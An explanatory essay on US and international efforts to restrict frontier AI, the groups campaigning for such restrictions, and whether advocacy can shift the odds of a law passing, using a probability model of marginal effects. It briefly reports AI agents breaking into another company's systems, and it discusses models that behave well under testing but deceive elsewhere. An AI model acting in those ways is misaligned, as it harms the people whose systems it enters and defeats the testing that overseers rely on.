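# Can public advocacy change the chances of restrictive AI policy?

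## Restrictive AI policy and the people who campaign for it

Public advocacy for restrictive AI policy is the attempt to persuade governments to delay, limit or forbid building the most capable AI systems. It became widely visible in 2023, when more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Three years later, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders was still quoting the letter, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, to support a bill that would halt data centre construction.

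By December 2026 the campaigners had professional staffs and allies in both houses of the US Congress, and the public largely shared their unease, but they had not won a federal law. People disagree about whether their work has brought one closer, or could. Some think it cannot, because strict rules will either come anyway or not come at all.

### What counts as restrictive

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The category changes as models improve, which makes it awkward to define in a statute. Legislators usually define it by the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to a summary issued in July by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).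 The summary places developers who spent heavily on AI over the preceding 36 months in higher tiers. A count of operations is fairly easy to check, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same computation.

Restrictive AI policy means binding rules that can delay, limit or forbid building or releasing frontier AI. A company's promise to be careful does not qualify, however sincere. A power that an official holds and may never use does. The main kinds run roughly as follows, from mild to severe, beginning with one that falls short of the definition and serves only as a comparison:

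1. Transparency duties oblige developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. A developer who does the paperwork may still build and release what it likes.
2. Licensing forbids the release of a model, or sometimes its training, until a regulator approves.
3. A power to block lets the government stop a particular model that it judges too dangerous.
4. Capability limits cap what models may be able to do, or how fast their abilities may grow.
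5. A pause halts development above some level until a date arrives or a condition holds.
6. A ban forbids a class of systems with no end date.

The order of the list is debatable in places. Licensing affects every covered model, while a blocking power affects only those that alarm somebody in office, so a strict licensing authority could easily hold back more than a timid official with a power to block. But the two ends of the list are clearly far apart, and ignoring this causes a good deal of the confusion about whether "regulation is coming". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those laws bear out a 2023 prediction that AI would be regulated, but nothing so far bears out a prediction of a pause.

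### Federal law in the United States

As of early December 2026, no federal statute restricts frontier AI. The executive branch has acted, but mostly by agreement with the companies. An executive order in June invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the scheme gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that another order followed in September alongside an accord with industry, and that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

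It is unclear how voluntary all this remains. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had commissioned a study of risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and control of the models themselves. In early December, the White House's "SI Force" gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

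If companies in practice wait for clearance, the framework can delay a model's release as surely as a licensing statute would. But the same president or the next one could easily drop it, because outsiders cannot read it and no act of Congress supports it. It is weaker than the binding rules campaigners want, but it still matters.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's continued opposition to regulation. Several congressional drafts went well beyond transparency. A July proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to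 Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Three later proposals are now the main candidates. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. (The comparison comes from journalists who plainly want strong regulation, so "strongest" is praise in their mouths; their account of the contents is useful either way.)

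The FRONTIER Act, from Democratic Rep. Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of these bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check the models. Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte co-led the July version, which would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as Policy Gradients explained at the time. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

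Sen. Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill, on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers of advanced models would need approval before releasing them, and here too independent organisations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act is the most far-reaching of the three bills and the only bipartisan one, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be legally liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models, could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities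 grow. Hashim and colleagues read that clause as enough to ban fully automated AI research. In its November announcement of the bill's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) emphasized civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. That power would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

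The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is among the more severe proposals on the list. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced it on September 3, citing the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, and introduced it later that month. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and direct the United States to seek international agreements to the same end, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than the word "superintelligence" normally suggests,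 and a regulator could arguably apply it to models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported at the time of the announcement that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

None of the four is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should make hearings and votes easier to get. But a president opposed to regulation can still veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

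The European Union has moved faster. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU hurried in 2023 to rework its AI Act to cover generative models. The final Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows the European Commission to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Under the Act's original timetable, that power took effect in August 2026. The United Kingdom has relied on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, and ministers have repeatedly delayed a promised law on the most powerful models.

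### The campaigners and their opponents

Advocacy here covers public attempts to change policy through protest, publications, open letters, media work or contact with legislators. Six organisations do much of it, and their goals are not all the same.

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, seeks an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe and until the public has a say in their use. It works mainly through volunteers, who hold street protests and write to their representatives. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, makes the same demand of the US government. Its founder, Holly Elmore, has made a point of demonstrating outside the offices of AI companies, and its members also lobby Congress.

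ControlAI, based in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff typically brief legislators one at a time and ask them to sign a public statement, and it gives citizens tools for contacting the same legislators. The Future of Life Institute, which is older and richer, organised the 2023 pause letter. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for going ahead. It also makes grants and lobbies in Washington and Brussels.

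The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, turned to campaigning after some two decades of technical research convinced its leaders that the research would not succeed in time. It now argues for an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. Its best-known campaign work is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Encode, which Sneha Revanur started as a school student in 2020, asks for much less: transparency, legal liability and independent checks. It drafts and sponsors bills, often in state legislatures, and mobilises young people to support them. Much of Encode's programme is not restrictive policy by the definition above, so the success of one of its transparency bills is weak evidence about the prospects of a pause.

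Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. A signatory could want the tools for slowing down without wanting to slow down yet.

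The most powerful opponent of restrictive AI policy is the Trump administration. It has resisted binding federal rules and, according to CSIS, opposed states' attempts to write their own, arguing that overregulation would chill AI development. Investors and executives who share that view fund their own political committees. The AI companies' positions are harder to classify. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing in 2023. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would favour a pause or a slowdown if other countries did the same, which commits them to little unless those countries act. A company that proposes a law may also be trying to prevent a stricter one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, accused Anthropic of this over a draft it had circulated in Congress, arguing that the draft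 was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### What the public wants

American opinion leans clearly towards the campaigners. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A single poll's result can depend on its wording, but *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

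Support for regulation looks higher still. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites Quinnipiac figures in which 91% of Americans want the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban, so people who would disagree sharply about the bills now before Congress can all say yes. The AP-NORC result has a different limitation, because people can think AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular law to slow it. These percentages also do not measure salience, the weight that voters or politicians give an issue compared with others. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major issue all over the country in the November midterm elections, but he is not a disinterested source.

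Even with those discounts, it is puzzling that Congress has passed no binding restriction. Eight times as many Americans think AI is developing too fast as think it is developing too slowly, and majorities in both parties think it is developing too fast. Public opinion may count for little on this subject, in which case winning over more of the public will not help much. Or the opinion may be widely held but not strongly felt, and legislators can safely ignore it until somebody organises the people who hold it.

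## The argument that advocacy is either unnecessary or futile

Some people look at the gap between what Americans tell pollsters and what Congress has passed, and conclude that campaigners are wasting their time. On this view, governments will restrict frontier AI when it frightens them enough, and until then no quantity of letters or marches will move them. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

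1. Either restrictive AI policy will come without advocacy, or it will not.
2. If it will, advocacy is unnecessary.
3. If it will not, advocacy is futile.
4. So advocacy changes nothing.

Few people state the whole argument this plainly. Usually one person defends the second premise and another defends the third. But in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained of "whiplash" from hearing both that nobody can stop AI and that society could stop it fairly easily, and he suspected some people of switching between the two claims as it suited them. The claims contradict each other, but the dilemma is attractive because campaigning seems pointless whichever one is right, so its defender doesn't have to choose.

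### Restriction without advocates

The best defence of the claim that advocacy is unnecessary is *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023) by Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI. Barnett criticised what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the tendency of people worried about AI to imagine that society would ignore the risks until it was too late. He argued that society already seemed to be paying attention, and pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI safety summit, a congressional hearing, a statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists, and the pause letter. All of this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. He expected the rules to grow stricter and wider in scope as the systems grew more powerful.

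Barnett had other reasons besides the trend. People think ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally don't want AI to kill everyone. AI would improve visibly over years, which would give regulators time to study each model's failures. Barnett also cited Stefan Schubert, who doubted that the public would react as little to a serious AI accident as it does to an oil spill. People understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, but they would be much more alarmed by harm from a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year.

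Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Deception here means, roughly, that a model behaves well when tested but would behave differently elsewhere. Regulators might, for example, require developers to test a model in a simulation or use a separate model as a lie detector.

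Barnett thought that if regulation was coming regardless, effort should go into making it good. His cautionary example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong bipartisan support. The law made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when nobody infringed a copyright, and some critics blame it for discouraging research in cryptography. Barnett therefore preferred careful, expert-guided policymaking to broad public advocacy.

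Even campaigners accept part of this argument. In a 2026 piece for PauseAI, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes acknowledged that governments had reached earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong political constituency behind them. They think AI is different because companies and states have much more to gain from continuing to develop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further than Barnett in an interview that Mowshowitz discussed. He said that if attitudes kept changing as they had over the previous year, the world would end up with something like a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely and was not hoping for it.

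Three years later, nothing like Bostrom's extrapolation has happened, and Barnett's more modest forecast has a mixed record. He was right that public concern would last. But President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Congress has still passed no binding restriction. In May 2026 the administration partly reversed itself, announcing voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, called this a striking turn for a government that had promised light-touch regulation. An administration unsympathetic to the campaigners had moved some way in their direction. Barnett's theory predicts this, because it holds that as the technology improves, even governments that would rather leave it alone become alarmed.

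Forecasters disagree about how far the turn will go. In early 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave an 82% chance to a question matching Barnett's forecast about deception, according to a list of markets on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* They also gave an 82% chance to testing requirements for frontier models by 2028, and 49% to a licensing requirement by the same year. Forecasters on Metaculus had been far more doubtful in August 2025, when they put the chance of a federal mandate for safety checks before January 20, 2029 at no more than 35%, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). Differences in wording and date may explain some of that gap of nearly fifty points, but probably not all of it. In May 2026, Manifold traders gave only a 26% chance to any new federal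 safety requirement on private AI developers or deployers by the end of the year, according to Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

Barnett's deadline is 2035, so nobody can check his prediction yet. Even if he is right, the result may not count as restrictive policy as defined here. For example, a rule requiring developers to test models for deception restricts them only if models that fail must stay off the market.

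A commenter on Barnett's post raised a more serious difficulty. Barnett was forecasting what would happen in a world with campaigners in it, but to show that they are unnecessary, he would need to forecast what would happen without them. Barnett replied that such a forecast would be relatively valueless, since the campaigners would almost certainly intervene. That is a fair reply if the aim is to predict American law in 2035, but it doesn't help somebody decide whether to stop campaigning. His evidence from 2023 has the same problem. He credited the flurry of official activity mainly to impressive new language models, citing the timing. But the pause letter and the extinction statement were themselves advocacy, and several commenters gave people worried about AI risk much of the credit for the rest. Mowshowitz more bluntly denied that concern was on track to be sufficient, and denied even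 more firmly that it would be if people stopped campaigning.

### Restriction out of reach

The claim that advocacy is futile rests mainly on the incentive to race. Legislators in Washington know that if the United States restricts frontier AI and China does not, China may end up with the more capable systems. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that any practical plan to pace AI progress must include some policy about China, whether to hold back Chinese development or to strike a deal. American campaigners can't pressure Chinese officials through their constituents. On this view, the most the campaigners can achieve is a domestic law that their own government will abandon as soon as it starts to hurt the country.

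In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts tried to gauge the strength of that incentive with some simple game theory. Grace imagined two players who each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Each player therefore does better by building, regardless of what the other does, which is the classic arms race. Grace then added a probability *p* that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units.

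If the rival holds back, a player can expect −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*, from building and zero from holding back. If the rival builds, a player can expect −1 − 10*p* from building, while a player who holds back is certain to lose ten units, either to the rival or to the catastrophe. Grace set *p* at 50%. Building alone then yields −1, which is worse than zero, and building alongside the rival yields −6, which is better than −10, so each player does best by copying the other. More generally, a player should always build if *p* is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and copy the rival in between.

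Grace says she made the numbers up, so they shouldn't be taken as real probabilities. But the model shows that the pressure to race depends on beliefs about how dangerous the technology is and what the rival will do. Campaigners try to change both beliefs. However, a policymaker who puts the danger at a few percent is still in an ordinary arms race, where a somewhat more frightening briefing doesn't reduce the pressure to race.

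Money is a more obvious obstacle, because a large AI company could easily outspend an advocacy group like PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes describe industry pressure on politicians as dense, concentrated and well funded. They report that PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than 15 countries.

Another objection is that public opinion has little leverage on a decision of this kind. Da Rui and Fournes list this among the strongest objections to their own work. In their hypothetical example, an expert briefs a member of the European Parliament, who more or less believes what she hears but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and her constituents write to her about other things. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that opinion lacks leverage only while nobody organises it. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, told their Brussels conference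 that she agreed with them but asked for more public support. This is some evidence for their view, though a politician might well say it to a room full of campaigners whether or not more support would change her vote.

Some people reach the same conclusion from a general theory of technology. *Human agency at stake* reduces their position to two theses: people discover the tree of possible technologies rather than create it, and they do not control their path through it. If both are true, a law can at most delay a technology's arrival. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. If they are right, people on each side may take the same failed bill as confirmation of their own theory.

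In reply to the fatalists, Grace listed technologies that she thought had real economic value but that people had held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, gene drives and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Different countries have shunned cloning and the genetic editing of babies without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a man who edited embryos that became children. Grace also suspected that people habitually treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited, so they dismiss a regulation as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project, and see a delay as no delay if it can't last forever.

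That last point is good, and it applies to more than AI. The list is less conclusive. Few of the technologies on it offered both a military advantage and an economic prize comparable to AI's. Nuclear weapons come closest, and they spread to several countries before any treaty limited them. The list also doesn't show who restrained each technology. If ordinary bureaucratic caution held back the strep vaccine, that case is evidence that restriction is possible, but also that it doesn't need campaigners. Grace argued only that people should consider slowing AI down, and she said she could go either way on whether any particular attempt was a good idea.

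Da Rui and Fournes, who were asking for donations, make a different reply. They argue that the belief that a pause is impossible is "self-fulfilling", because people who hold it do not try to bring one about. This could happen if, for example, each of a thousand sympathetic legislators stayed silent because she thought the others would. But the belief is self-fulfilling only if trying would have worked. Otherwise the pessimists are correct, and their pessimism does no harm. Da Rui and Fournes therefore cannot use this point to show that advocacy works, because they have to assume that it does.

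### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers knew an argument of the same form and called it the Idle Argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Cicero's *De Fato* (Rackham's 1942 translation) gives the standard version. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call one. One or the other is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

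The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate and still rejected the conclusion. According to Cicero, he divided facts into simple and complex ones. Socrates' death on a certain day might be a simple fact, settled whatever he does. The birth of Laius's son, Oedipus, is a complex one, because it cannot happen unless Laius sleeps with a woman. Similarly, if Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it would be foolish to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such linked events "condestinate", in Rackham's translation, meaning that they are fated together. You may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result.

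Nobody who dismisses AI campaigns needs to believe in fate, and Cicero saw that the Idle Argument does not need it either. One can replace "it is your fate to recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover" and reach the same conclusion. The modern version starts from a similar truism, that a law will either pass or not. Chrysippus' answer works equally well against it. A restrictive law may be on its way *because* people are campaigning for it, and then the truth of "it will pass" is no reason for them to go home. (By the same reasoning, AI companies could dismiss their lobbyists, and they show no sign of doing so.)

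But Chrysippus' answer shows only that the inference is bad. It leaves open whether a given law depends on a given campaign, as Milo's wrestling match depends on an opponent, or is unaffected by it, as the day of Socrates' death is unaffected by his breakfast. Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought the whole reply careless because, if prior causes settle everything, they also settle whether we call the doctor, and then nothing is in our power. Someone deciding whether to campaign can set aside this dispute about free will, since it arises equally for every other choice she makes.

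The economist Albert Hirschman found both halves of this argument in ordinary politics. In an American Prospect article revisiting his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, he described the "futility thesis" as the claim that attempts at social engineering are powerless to alter the natural order of things. Conservatives had used it against reform since the French Revolution, and it resembles the claim that no campaign can stop the AI race. He noticed that reformers, for their part, recommended policies on the grounds that history was bringing them anyway, which resembles the claim that AI regulation is coming by default. Hirschman advised reformers to stop saying that history was on their side.

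Hirschman used "futility thesis" to classify a recurring argument, but people often treat the label as a refutation. An argument can recur because it is sometimes right. Hirschman himself told reformers to take conservative objections seriously, since opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers.

### The missing cases

The AI version fails because "it will not" means different things in the first and third premises. In the first, it means that restriction will not come *without advocacy*, which makes the premise trivially true, since a law either would pass without campaigners or would not. For the third premise to show that advocacy is futile, it must mean that restriction will not come *even with advocacy*. That does not follow from the first meaning, just as "he will not recover without a doctor" does not imply that the doctor can't help. Using the stronger meaning throughout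 would repair the third premise but make the first false, because the first would then omit the possibility that a law passes with advocacy and fails without it.

Setting out every combination makes the omission easy to see. Take one campaign and one definite event, say that Congress enacts a power to block dangerous models by the end of 2028. There are four possibilities, and a letter can stand for the probability of each:

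| | Would pass without the campaign | Would fail without the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the campaign** | passes either way (*a*) | passes only with the campaign (*d*) |
| **Fails with the campaign** | fails only because of the campaign (*b*) | fails either way (*c*) |

The four add up to 100%. The probability that the law passes is *a* + *d* with the campaign and *a* + *b* without it. The campaign's marginal effect is the difference, *d* − *b*. The dilemma covers only *a* and *c*. It leaves out *d*, which is the reason for campaigning, and *b*, the chance that the campaign defeats a law that would otherwise have passed.

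Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 20%, *c* is 76%, *d* is 3% and *b* is 1%. The law then has a 23% chance of passing with the campaign and a 21% chance without it. There is a 96% probability that the campaign will turn out to have been either unnecessary or futile, but it still raises the law's chance of passing by two percentage points.

A very different campaign could produce the same two-point increase. If *a* were 11%, *c* 67%, *d* 12% and *b* 10%, the law would again have a 23% chance with the campaign and a 21% chance without it. But this campaign would decide the outcome more than a fifth of the time, and in nearly half of those cases the result would be the opposite of what the campaigners wanted. Campaigners can learn from the marginal effect whether a campaign helps on balance, but not how much damage they risk.

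Forecasts of whether a law will pass are even less informative about whether advocacy matters. Manifold's traders, for example, gave a licensing requirement by 2028 a 49% chance. One trader might think that fear of AI in Washington will decide the matter whatever advocates do, and be unsure only how strong that fear will be. For her, *a* is 49%, *c* is 51%, and *d* is zero. Another might expect a close vote that a well-run campaign could tip, with *a* at 39%, *d* at 10%, and *c* at 51%. Both would bet at 49%, but they would disagree about whether to campaign. Barnett's 60–90% therefore can't support the "unnecessary" half of the argument, even if it is correct, because it is an estimate of *a* + *d* and the argument needs an estimate of *a* alone.

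The event has to be definite because a vague one makes the dilemma more plausible. "Regulation will come eventually" may be nearly certain, which leaves almost no room for *d*. "A licensing law will come by 2028" is far from certain, and a campaign that brought such a law forward by three years could decide whether that happened without changing whether regulation came eventually. The same reasoning applies to how strict the regulation is. Barnett wanted people to work on making regulation thoughtful and well targeted, and that work has its own *d*, which is the chance that a good clause gets into a bill only because somebody argued for it. If the dilemma were sound, it would rule out his recommendation as well as the protests, since the good clause would either get in anyway or not get in at all. His claim was about where effort does the most good, which is a sensible kind of claim but different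 from saying that effort does nothing.

A critic can still argue that *d* is very small without claiming that this follows from logic alone. The critic might say that incentives to race, industry money and a hostile president make *c* large, and that most of what remains belongs to *a*, because a government frightened enough to restrict AI will not need a campaign to push it. Someone who expects a disaster to force governments to act, and thinks campaigners are irrelevant both before and after it, holds a view of this kind. It may be true, but it is an empirical claim about how legislatures behave, so critics who make it need to estimate *d* and give some evidence for their estimate, just as campaigners do.

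Anyone estimating *d* also has to specify which advocacy it covers. Removing every AI campaign of the past three years could plausibly shift the chance of a law by several points, even if removing a single open letter shifted it by only a thousandth of a point. Critics of advocacy tend to have the single letter in mind, while defenders are thinking of the whole movement, so both can be right even when they believe they disagree.

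## What it means to shift the odds at the margin

A campaign's marginal effect, *d* − *b*, is the difference between a policy's probability with the campaign and without it, including the effects of how other people would react in each case. If a group cancels a march, some of its volunteers will write letters instead, its donors may pay for something else, and a company that had planned a rebuttal can save its money. If the march goes ahead, it may bring out people who act only because others do. A group that raises $100,000 from people who would otherwise have given it to a better group may well have a negative marginal effect, even if its own work is good.

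A movement's total effect is the difference between the world as it is and a world in which none of its campaigns took place. The average effect is that total divided by the number of campaigns, and it is usually what people mean when they say that campaigns "work". Neither number measures what one more campaign would do.

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken today, he orders a crate that he would not have ordered if any one of them had not bought. If 67 people buy one, he orders two crates, and no single purchase makes a difference, because 66 purchases would have produced the same order. The 67 customers together are still responsible for an order of 50 chickens.

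Something similar can happen in politics. Suppose a committee chair will hold a hearing on an AI bill if at least ten organisations ask for one, and thirty do. The movement won the hearing, but the chair would have held it without any one of those organisations, and a thirty-first request would have made no difference. If only nine have asked, the movement has achieved nothing so far, but one more request would win the hearing.

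All thirty organisations could fairly claim some credit, and a donor who wants to reward past work might divide it equally among them. Kagan rejected this approach, in which each of *n* people answers for one *n*th of the result, as a guide to action, because a person's share of the credit or blame for a joint result has no particular connection with what her own act changed. For example, an organisation can deserve a thirtieth of the credit for a hearing that would have happened without it.

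### The starting probability

How much a campaign adds to a law's chances depends on how likely the law already was. A common model for this is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It converts log-odds into probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Adding 0.2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.22, whatever they were to begin with.

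| Chance without the campaign | Chance after a push of 0.2 in log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 2.4% | 0.4 |
| 50% | about 55% | 5 |
| 98% | about 98.4% | 0.4 |

The same push raises a law's chances by more than ten times as many percentage points when they are near 50% as when they are near 0% or 100%. This gives some support to both halves of the dilemma, since someone who thinks a law is nearly certain and someone who thinks it is nearly impossible are both right to expect little from one more campaign. Still, going from 2% to 2.4% raises the law's chances by about a fifth, which could matter a good deal to someone who cares enough about the outcome.

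The 2024 US presidential election was a real example of the steep middle. In *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) supposed that Kamala Harris would have an even chance of winning if she was predicted to get 51.6% of the two-party vote. A prediction of 52% would then give her about a 60% chance, so a shift of four voters in a thousand, too few for any poll to detect, would raise her chance of winning by about ten percentage points.

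The effect of each campaign also depends on how many others there are. If a law starts with a 2% chance of passing and every campaign adds 0.2 to its log-odds, the first campaign raises the chance by 0.4 percentage points. Ten campaigns bring it to about 13%, and removing any one of them, including the first, would then lower it by about two points. Forty campaigns bring it to about 98.4%, an average gain of 2.4 points per campaign, but removing any one of the forty would lower it by less than half a point. Early organisers who saw almost no result were therefore not necessarily wasting their time, and an organiser who joins when the movement is already winning may add very little.

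All of this assumes that a campaign gives the same push in log-odds wherever the law starts, and nobody has shown that for AI legislation. The first open letter may get more attention than the twentieth, and legislators may ignore arguments about a bill they think has no chance. Even if the push is constant, its effect at very low or very high probabilities depends heavily on the shape of the curve. On the logistic curve, a push that lifts an even chance to 60% lifts a 2% chance to 3%. If the unpredictable part of politics follows a bell curve instead, the same push lifts 2% to about 3.6%, a gain more than 50% larger. Campaigns for a pause or a ban probably start from low chances like these, where the model is least reliable.

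The curve is more seriously misleading when a law needs several independent approvals. A bill that must clear a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, with an even chance at each, has a one in sixteen chance overall, or 6.25%. A campaign that adds 0.2 to the log-odds in the Senate alone raises the bill's chance to about 6.9%. If it adds 0.2 at all four stages, the chance rises to about 9.1%. If a bill with the same 6.25% chance faced only one serious obstacle, adding 0.2 to the log-odds there would raise its chance to about 7.5%. Estimating how much a campaign can add therefore requires knowing where the bill is likely to fail, as well as its overall chance.

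One hostile official can make success elsewhere nearly useless. If a bill has a 50% chance of passing the Senate and the president has only a 2% chance of signing it, its chance of becoming law is 1%, ignoring veto overrides. A campaign that guaranteed Senate passage would raise that to 2%. In practice the approvals are not fully independent. Whatever frightens senators probably frightens the president too, so the bill's real chance may be higher than multiplying the stages suggests.

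### Acts that rarely tip a result

One letter or one volunteer will most likely have no effect on a law, but has a very small chance of deciding the outcome. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such acts are worth doing, mostly using voting and buying chicken as examples.

Kagan argues that they often are. As a consequentialist, he judges acts by their results, and he thinks that buying a factory-farmed chicken causes more suffering than pleasure if it leads to one more chicken being raised. If a butcher orders 25 chickens after every 25 sales, a shopper who does not know how many people have bought before her has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so on average her purchase adds one chicken. The average is the same for any order size *T*, because she has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering an order for *T* chickens. By the same reasoning, each of 10,000 letter-writers would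 have, on average, about a ten-thousandth of the effect of the law they are asking for.

Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, replied that the chance of tipping a result can be far smaller than one in *n*. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so buyer number 18,001 would add 5,000 shirts to production. Given the sales record, a customer's chance of being that buyer is far below 1 in 5,000, so she should expect to add almost nothing, rather than the roughly one shirt that Kagan's method might suggest.

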